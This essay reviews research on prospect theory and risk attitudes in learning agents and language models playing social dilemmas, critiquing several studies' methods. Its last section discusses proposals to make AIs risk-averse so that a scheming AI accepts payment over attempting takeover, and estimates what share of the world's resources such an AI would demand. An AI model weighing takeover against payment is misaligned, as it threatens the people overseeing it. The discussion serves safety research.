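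The contributor gained 1 coin on average, but the agent considers the policy worth almost nothing. (The formula in the 2015 paper shifts the weights for gains by one rank, so the best sample gets none. This hardly matters with thousands of samples, but here it would cut the value of the gains from 1.22 to 0.54.)

To improve the policy, Prashanth and colleagues nudge all its parameters in a random direction and then in the opposite one, estimate the prospect value of each version, and move towards the better one. This method becomes inefficient when a policy has many parameters.

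Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient directly. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes the actions in a game more probable in proportion to the game's return. Theirs replaces the return with a score. It divides the value of a gain into slices and multiplies each slice by the slope of the weighting function at the probability of doing better than that slice. It treats losses similarly and subtracts them. Using the same four games for the comparison, the scores are −2.9, 0, 0.9 and 1.8, so ending 2 coins down changes the policy more than ending 4 coins up. (The actual algorithm draws a separate sample for the comparison.)

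The classic weighting formula has an infinite slope at probabilities of 0 and 1, so a game that beat every game in the comparison sample would get an infinite score. Lepel and Barakat's guarantees therefore require a smoothed formula. They ensure only a policy that no small adjustment would noticeably improve, which may not be the best policy. The steepness also means that estimation needs more samples. By Prashanth and colleagues' bound, ten times the precision takes 100 times as many samples with a smooth weighting function, but about 1,900 times as many with the classic one.

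In one test, Lepel and Barakat's agent chose between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing, and then between the same amounts as losses. It took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, as people tend to. An ordinary learner gambled on the gain and took the sure loss, while a learner with a single concave utility function chose the sure amount both times. The new method also scaled better to larger grid worlds than random perturbation did.

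An earlier project, *Deep CPT-RL* (2021), trained neural-network agents on the prospect value of whole episodes in a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd. The agents had bad outcomes less often, and their best outcomes were only slightly worse.

### Why the usual value equation fails

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the next reward plus the average value of the situation that follows. The equation works because an average of averages is the overall average, but prospect values lack this property. Suppose an agent wins a prize only if two coin tosses both come up heads. If the agent weights the overall 25% chance directly, the weight is 0.29, but if it weights the 50% chance on each toss separately, the combined weight is 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.18.

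A prospect-theory agent also needs to know how much it has already earned. Suppose it has one stag hunt left, its partner is 60% likely to join in, and it weighs losses in its total earnings 2.25 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.25). If it is already well above its reference point, it can't end with a loss, so it hunts stag. If a hare would leave it exactly at its reference point, it hunts hare. Lepel and Barakat prove that the agent needs to remember only the current situation, the time and the reward so far. They also prove that probability weighting can make a randomised policy the best one, even for an agent acting alone.

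Some researchers change the objective so that it still satisfies a recursive equation. In this *nested* version, the agent applies the prospect-theory calculation at every step to the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (2024), Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues chose this version because it lets agents learn continually in a game with no fixed end. They point out that no cognitive research has established which version better describes people.

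Nesting makes the agent apply loss aversion to the same future loss again at every step. Consider an agent with the 1992 value function that discounts each round by 10%. It values a steady gain of 1 coin per round at about 3.5 and a steady loss of 1 coin per round at about −400, while a risk-neutral agent would value them at 10 and −10. The loss weighs more than 100 times as much as the gain, although λ is only 2.25. Ghaemi and colleagues' proof that the value estimates converge has a separate problem. It requires a condition that they say the usual power functions meet, but a power function with an exponent below 1 violates the condition because its slope is infinite at zero.

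An agent can look loss-averse without any prospect theory in its design. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies ordinary reward maximisers that must avoid a catastrophic state. Near that state, the best policy is to play safe when conditions tend to improve, even if the risky action has a higher average immediate reward, and to gamble when conditions tend to worsen. Agents that learned by trial and error showed the same pattern. Cautious behaviour in a group of agents is therefore weak evidence about their value functions, at least if the agents can go bankrupt.

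### Loss aversion in groups of learners

Ghaemi and colleagues tested the nested method on four agents that each chose a level of involvement with the others, either 0, 1 or 2. Choosing 0 gave an agent a low, safe reward of about 0.5. Choosing 1 or 2 added a gain or loss proportional to its own involvement and the average involvement of the others, with a random coefficient between −2.5 and 2.5. Over eight runs, agents with higher loss aversion (λ) chose 0 more often, both when all four had λ = 2.6 and when one had λ = 3.2 and the rest 2.6.

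The researchers call this social isolation. It differs from free-riding because an agent that chooses 0 gets nothing from the others' involvement, whereas an agent that keeps its coins in a public goods game still takes its share of the pool. The result is closer to the stag hunt, where cautious agents also retreat to a safe option. The comparison with risk-neutral agents is less controlled than the comparison between levels of λ, because the risk-neutral agents stored values differently. Ghaemi and colleagues also say they couldn't verify the conditions for a unique equilibrium in this game.

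Lalmohammed, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans*, added prospect theory to MADDPG, a standard algorithm in which each agent has an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that evaluates them. During training, the critic sees what every agent does. They tried the result, CPT-MADDPG, on three tasks:

| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| A predator chases prey | A "moderate" setting produced occasional spikes in reward. An "extreme" setting learned more slowly and earned less. |
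| Agents spread out to cover landmarks | The moderate setting learned faster and ended with similar coverage to ordinary agents. The extreme setting covered much less. |
| Bidders compete in an auction | Prospect-theory bidders bid more. They earned more at first but later lost money. |

The covering task is the only cooperative one, and it isn't a social dilemma because the agents have the same reward function and gain nothing by leaving the work to others. The extreme agents did badly because they were reluctant to approach landmarks where they might collide. This result shows that caution can hurt coordination, but not whether loss-averse agents would contribute when they would get a higher reward by keeping what they have.

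In the same task, letting agents see each other's prospect-theory utilities did not change coverage, even when their risk attitudes differed. Letting them adjust their own parameters during training prevented them from stabilizing. Cooperation may therefore depend on how stable an agent's risk attitude is, as well as on what that attitude is, because partners have to learn how the agent behaves.

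These results are hard to attribute to prospect theory. In the paper's main equations, the critic is ordinary, and the prospect value only scales the actor's updates by a positive number. That changes how fast an agent learns but not which policies it can settle on. Adam, the optimiser used in the experiments, would cancel much of the change in speed. Other equations in the paper put prospect theory into the critic, so the code may differ from the main equations.

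The paper also labels parameters inconsistently. It treats the classic human parameters as extreme in the pursuit task but moderate in the covering task. For the covering task, it describes them as risk-seeking in the text and risk-averse in the list of settings.

The auction result points to a learning failure, although Lalmohammed and colleagues compare it with overbidding by people. A bidder can lose money only by bidding more than the item is worth to it, and bidding nothing is always safer than overbidding. An agent that followed cumulative prospect theory correctly would never settle on such bids, and loss aversion would make them even less attractive.

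### Expected-utility and prospect-theory players together

Waldner and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two kinds of player in social dilemmas. They used three types of agent:

- An *expected-utility learner*, which they call an AI, learns the long-run reward from each of its actions.
- A *prospect learner*, which represents a person, learns a separate value for each combination of its own and its opponent's actions. It estimates how likely the opponent is to take each action, and applies the 1992 theory when it chooses.
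- An *informed player*, which represents an expert, knows the payoffs and doesn't learn. It assumes that its opponent will make the best reply to whatever it does, and picks the action that then gives it the most value.

The prospect players' reference point moved during play, following their own recent rewards, the value they expected given their beliefs, or their opponent's recent rewards. Learners had either no memory of past rounds or memory of the last two. Each run lasted 50,000 steps.

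In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly every pairing ended in mutual defection, as expected from the dominance result. Two rounds of memory are enough for strategies that reward cooperation, such as win-stay, lose-shift, but most pairs with memory still defected. Without memory, a prospect learner that measured itself against an informed player's rewards cooperated about 10% of the time. With memory, two prospect learners that measured themselves against their own past rewards also cooperated some of the time. Waldner and colleagues couldn't explain either of these two exceptions.

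One possible cause is the rule for ties. If an agent's two actions differed in value by less than 0.1, it chose between them almost at random. A near-tie in one choice out of five would produce about 10% cooperation. The same rule may explain another of Waldner and colleagues' games, where prospect learners took an action they had learned was worse about 10% of the time. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, because both values were far above the reference point and so seemed nearly equal. But an agent that always took the higher value would do so however small the gap, so shrinking the gap can affect its choice only through the rule for ties.

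### Stag hunt and chicken

Their stag hunt paid each player 3 for hunting stag together and 1 for hunting hare together. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 2 and the stag hunter nothing. The pairings ended up as follows:

| Pairing | No memory | Two rounds of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two expected-utility learners | Hare | Each action about half the time |
| Expected-utility and prospect learner | Stag, except hare with the belief-based reference point | Stag, except half and half when measuring against the opponent's rewards |
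| Two prospect learners | Stag, except half and half with the belief-based reference point | Stag |
| Any pairing with an informed player | Stag | Stag |

The evidence that prospect theory helped players cooperate is weak. Without memory, the prospect-theory calculation changed at most about 0.4% of choices, and with memory it changed even fewer. A few changes early in learning could have moved a pair towards stag, but the two learners also differed in that only the prospect learner tracked its opponent's behaviour and stored values for joint actions. Isolating the effect of preferences would require comparing the prospect learner with an expected-utility maximiser that had the same beliefs and memory.

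The informed player's success doesn't depend on prospect theory either. It assumes that its partner will match its choice, so it compares a payoff of 3 for stag with 1 for hare and chooses stag under any increasing value function. The lasting half-and-half play may again come from the rule for ties, because Waldner and colleagues found that the expected-utility learners valued both actions equally.

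The moving reference point could still matter a great deal in theory. If we apply the 1992 parameters directly to the payoffs of a single hunt, the cooperation threshold is:

| Player | Cooperation threshold |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.50 |
| Prospect theory, counting from 1 after hunting hare together | 0.83 |
| Prospect theory, counting from 3 after hunting stag together | 0.34 |

A player used to a payoff of 3 sees a hare as a certain loss and will gamble on an unreliable partner to avoid it, while a player used to 1 sees a failed stag hunt as a loss and needs much more assurance that the partner will cooperate. A reference point that follows recent rewards would therefore entrench whichever outcome came first, as in the public goods game with separate accounts. Waldner and colleagues applied prospect theory to learned long-run values, which can drift far from the reference point.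 This may be why the effect barely showed.

In chicken, two players drive towards each other and choose whether to swerve. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one does, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they crash and get −10 each. An expected-utility player should drive straight only if the other is at least 90% likely to swerve. A player who has all the 1992 parameters and measures gains and losses from zero needs to be about 98% sure that the other will swerve, so prospect theory should make players more willing to swerve.

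The experiment gives little support for this. Without memory, the prospect learner did better than the expected-utility learner with two of the three reference points. Informed players beat every learner by always driving straight, but two informed players crashed every time they played each other. The same assumption about the opponent that leads them to commit to the cooperative action in the stag hunt leads them to commit to the aggressive one in chicken, because each expects the other to give way.

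With two rounds of memory, some pairs of learners swerved around 80% of the time and others around 60%. Their average rewards were close to zero when the reference point followed past rewards. Players who swerved 60% of the time and chose independently would crash in 16% of rounds and average −1.6, so such pairs must have used the shared history to avoid crashing. In some pairings, prospect theory changed more than 7% of the prospect learner's choices, far more than in the stag hunt, but these weren't consistently the pairings that departed from the usual equilibria.

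### When no equilibrium exists

Prospect theory can leave a game without an equilibrium if the players have to randomise, because a player can find a mixture of two actions worse than either action alone. In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, the player is indifferent between its actions, so any mixture of them is just as good.

An agent that uses the 1992 probability weights and values coins linearly values an even chance of 100 coins the same as a sure 42. If it picks between them at random with equal odds, it has a 25% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 42 and a 25% chance of nothing. It values that combination at only 40.7, so it would rather take either option outright. If a game can be stable only when this player randomises, the game has no equilibrium. The economist Vincent Crawford made this point in 1990 about players who dislike randomising.

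Waldner and colleagues included a game named after Crawford's counterexample and found that every pairing settled on fixed actions. They interpret this as confirmation, but ordinary theory also predicts fixed actions under the payoffs printed in their paper, because each player has an action that is better whatever the other does.

A game studied by Jack Ochs is a better test. The first player gets 4 if both players choose the first action and 1 if both choose the second. The second player gets 1 whenever their choices differ. In the ordinary equilibrium, the first player chooses the first action half the time and the second player chooses it 20% of the time. (Waldner and colleagues print these two figures in the wrong order.) Leclerc finds that no equilibrium exists when the players follow prospect theory and treat their own random choice of action as a gamble.

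Leclerc's solution, the *equilibrium in beliefs*, treats these probabilities as the players' expectations of each other. It then only requires that each action the second player thinks the first might take is a best choice for the first, and vice versa. In Ochs' game, this gives probabilities of about 50% and 5%. Some of Waldner and colleagues' pairs came close, at roughly 50% and 10%, but in others both players chose the first action half the time. With two of the reference points, prospect theory changed almost half of the choices, so it clearly affected behaviour here, unlike in the stag hunt.

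*Nonstationary Discounted Stochastic Games under Prospect Theory* (2024) instead models players who distort only the probabilities of other players' actions. A player knows its own strategy, so it has no reason to misjudge the probabilities of its own actions. It then values a mixture of actions at the ordinary average of its values for those actions, so the coin toss above would again be worth 42. This is a simple change to the code, and it removes an agent's aversion to its own randomness while keeping its doubts about its partners.

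## Risk attitudes and contributions of language-model agents

When designers build prospect theory into a learning algorithm, they choose the agent's exponent and loss aversion. Nobody sets these numbers in a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, so researchers offer it gambles and infer its attitude to risk from its choices, much as Tversky and Kahneman did with students.

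### Fitting prospect theory to a model's choices

A short series of bets gives a rough estimate of loss aversion (λ). In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT and Qwen chose whether to accept lotteries with a fixed gain of $6 and a varying loss. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, and the researchers take the midpoint, 1.35.

Jingru Jia and colleagues fitted the full version of prospect theory to language models in 2024. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the theory describes the models at all. They took 35 pairs of lotteries from an experiment with people, gave each pair to a model 256 times, and set minimum standards for how well the fitted theory had to predict the choices.

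| | Exponent | λ | Adequate fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

The lowest values of λ imply near-indifference to losses, and the highest are about one and a half times the human figure. The exponents vary less, and all are below the human one. In Wang and colleagues' formula, a lower exponent means stronger risk aversion, although they describe the result as slightly weaker risk aversion than people show. The formula also has no separate parameter for how consistently a model chooses, so a low exponent may partly reflect erratic choices. They also told the commercial models not to calculate averages, which an agent in a real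 task would be free to do.

Other estimates are closer to neutral. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) puts Qwen's exponent for gains at 1.06 and its λ at 1.54. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found values of λ between 0.88 and 1.59 across nine models, including Llama 4 Maverick, which no version of the theory fitted well. Five of the nine took a gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. When the two were equal, most models chose the sure amount. A model that follows this pattern is cautious mainly in breaking ties, so its caution would seldom change what it does in a game.

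The way a researcher presents a choice can affect the result more than which model is tested. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people variants of three pairs of gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much as a risk-neutral agent would. Conversational models changed their choices depending on the order of the options, gain or loss wording, whether they had to explain themselves, and whether they saw stated odds or a list of past payoffs.

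Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both of these studies. Its estimated exponent was 0.50 in Wang and colleagues' lotteries, 0.93 in Ge and colleagues' gambles with stated odds, and 1.57 when the same gambles were shown as past payoffs. Consider a stag hunt that pays 4 for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Based on curvature alone, these exponents imply that the model would hunt stag only if the probability of its partner doing so were at least 71%, 52% or 34%, respectively. The estimates also depend on the statistical model, as Ge and colleagues' human data gave an exponent of 0.87 under one version of prospect theory and 0.04 under another.

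When Wang and colleagues replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", most models' exponents barely changed but their loss aversion shifted, even though the researchers had matched each word to the probability that each model assigned to it. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) attributes models' risk appetite partly to the scenario in which the choice appears. Personas have had less effect, with an assigned gender or age making little difference to the fitted parameters in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025).

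### Contributions in public goods games

Early tests of models in social dilemmas gave mixed results. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of shared resources, smaller models often used up the resource. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that contribute to a shared pool rather than harvest from one. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6 on contributions. In every round, each agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without these sanctions.

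| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning can undermine cooperation, and o1-mini's written justifications mention maximising its own payoff by free-riding. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, so the amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

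*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) is a cleaner test because it holds the model fixed. GPT-4o played one round in a group of four whose pooled contributions were doubled, the same structure as the four-agent game. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered immediately, and far less often when it first reasoned step by step. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 57.7%.

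Later models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, pooled ten games, three of them public goods games, and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models faced different opponents, because the larger models played only scripted strategies while the smaller ones also played each other. The differences among the larger models are easier to interpret and still wide. The cooperation rate fell from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro to 36% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 23% for GPT-5.3 to 48% for GPT-5.4, so upgrading an agent may make it much more or much less cooperative.

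Models respond to some of the same things as people. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation rose with the multiplier and fell faster with instructions in Vietnamese than in English. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared open models with published human results. First-round contributions were close to the human level for eight of eleven models, but no model matched the human level in the final round.

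### When the size of the risk changes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the most informative test of 2026 models, uses the collective-risk dilemma, again with six players, 40 units each and a target of 120, so a fair share is 20 units. It varies the risk of losing everything from 0 to 100%. The group does best on average if it contributes nothing when the risk is below 50% and just reaches the target when the risk is above 50%.

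The original instructions spoke of a "climate account" and never stated the player's goal. Another version used neutral wording and told each model that only its own final cash mattered. Average contributions were:

| Model | Original: no risk | Original: 10% and 90% risk combined | Own cash: no risk | Own cash: 10% risk | Own cash: 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
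| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the original instructions, four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero. Contributing then protects nothing and helps nobody, so neither caution nor altruism can explain it. Huynh and colleagues call such a contribution a default, meaning that it stays nearly the same as the incentives change. When asked in separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually identified which strategy paid more on average at each risk level, but they went on contributing the same amount.

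A default level of contribution can look like stable cooperation until the partners change. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in every game. With one Qwen agent in the group, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin for a shortfall. Groups of Claude agents contributed slightly more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen agent in the group.

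Could strong risk aversion explain the contributions at 10% risk? An agent that is sure of the other five again chooses between a certain 20 units and a gamble on 40. With a value function x^β it should pay if the risk is above

1 − (1/2)^β.

For that threshold to fall to 10%, β must be below about 0.15. The lowest exponent in Wang and colleagues' table is 0.43, which gives a threshold of 26%, and an exponent of 0.87 gives 45%. Those estimates come from different models, so they aren't conclusive, but none suggests enough caution to produce a fair-share contribution at 10% risk.

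### The missing experiment

No study published by December 2026 appears to measure or change a language model's risk attitude and then observe its contributions. Huynh and colleagues varied the risk in the game but not the models' attitudes to it. Affonso reports a risk-taking score alongside cooperation, but the score comes from games such as chicken, where choices depend as much on doubt about the opponent as on attitude to risk. One version of Bin Tareaf's instructions labels the actions as safer and riskier, which changes the description of the game rather than the agent.

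Comparing existing models wouldn't be enough to show whether risk aversion affects contributions. Training for mathematical reasoning seems to bring models close to risk neutrality, and reasoning also lowers contributions in some experiments. Risk-averse models could therefore contribute more than risk-neutral ones even if risk aversion itself had no effect.

A better experiment would make several versions of one model that differ in risk attitude. One way is to strengthen or weaken internal features linked to risky choices, as in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026). This shifted the model's threshold for accepting a gamble more smoothly than rewording the prompt did. Another way is fine-tuning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) argues that a model trained to hold a defined preference should behave coherently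 across games without new instructions for each.

The researchers would first check each version on lotteries, in several wordings and in the same units as the game, and measure its generosity separately. Each version would then play scripted partners whose behaviour it knows, under a stated goal of maximising its own value. If the training had worked, the versions should start to cooperate at these points:

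| Game | Quantity varied | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-agent game, one round | Others' contributions | Never | Never | Never |
| Stag hunt (4, 2 and 0) | Chance that the partner hunts stag | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Four-agent game with a 6-coin fine for keeping | Chance of the fine | 29% | 33% | 43% |
| Collective-risk dilemma | Chance of losing everything | 29% | 50% | 75% |

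Risk aversion should delay cooperation in the stag hunt and bring it forward in the last two games. These opposite effects would distinguish it from kindness, because training that merely made a model kinder would make it cooperate sooner in every game. Any contributions in the first row, or in the collective-risk dilemma at zero risk, would show that the training had not removed a default tendency to contribute.

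### Paying risk-averse AIs to cooperate

A separate proposal, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, would use risk aversion to support cooperation between AI systems and people. It argues that companies should train AIs to value extra resources less the more they have, whatever else they want. If such an AI turned out to have harmful goals, it might accept a modest, reliable payment rather than take a small chance of seizing power. If its goals were good, the paper argues, it would remain useful.

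In an abstract of the proposal, Elliott Thornley gives the example of an AI that takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the AI values an amount x at x^β, this choice requires β below about 0.76. If an attempted takeover had an even chance of winning all the world's resources and otherwise left the AI with nothing, a risk-neutral AI would want half of those resources to abstain. An AI with β = 0.5 would want a quarter, and one with β = 0.1 about a thousandth. An AI that only just preferred the $40 would want about 40%, so for a small payment to be enough, the value function must be much more curved than the example requires, at least at high stakes.

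A bounded value function, such as 1 − e^(−x/s), works better. Here s is an amount of money the designer chooses, and a sure payment of 0.69s is worth as much as an even chance of unlimited wealth.

Caution favours the agreement because it is the safe option, like hunting hare in the stag hunt. The agreement becomes less safe if the AI doubts that people will pay. At β = 0.5 and with an even chance of a successful takeover, an AI that is 80% sure of payment would want 39% of everything, instead of the 25% it would accept if it were certain. If it is only 50% sure, it would accept nothing less than everything. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* treats credible commitment as a fundamental challenge for such deals. Forethought replies that the payments would cost people little, and that a long record of making them would build trust.

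Developers can train risk aversion only on small gambles, but they want it to apply to enormous ones. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* tested whether it carries over in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model chose a safe "Cooperate" option in about 2% of situations with astronomical stakes before low-stakes training, and in around 70% afterward. This is a large shift, but the trained model still rejected cooperation in about three situations out of ten. The choices were also hypothetical, and answers to hypothetical gambles change easily with wording.

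Critics doubt that training for risk aversion would hold for much more capable systems. One commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* would be surprised if anything like current methods could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse. The authors say they are unsure, but think the chances are better for earlier systems, which could then help align later ones. Forethought also acknowledges that an AI might reason its way out of being risk-averse. Others object that people can pay only for work they can evaluate, which could rule out some of the most valuable safety research.

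Another critic would prefer risk-seeking AIs, because they might attempt takeovers that were almost certain to fail and so give people clear evidence of danger. An AI that accepts a payment gives weaker evidence about its goals. The authors reply that deals can also buy useful work without risking a successful takeover, and that additional evidence loses value faster than additional work. They would choose risk-averse AIs over risk-neutral ones, though they say a mix of the two might be best.
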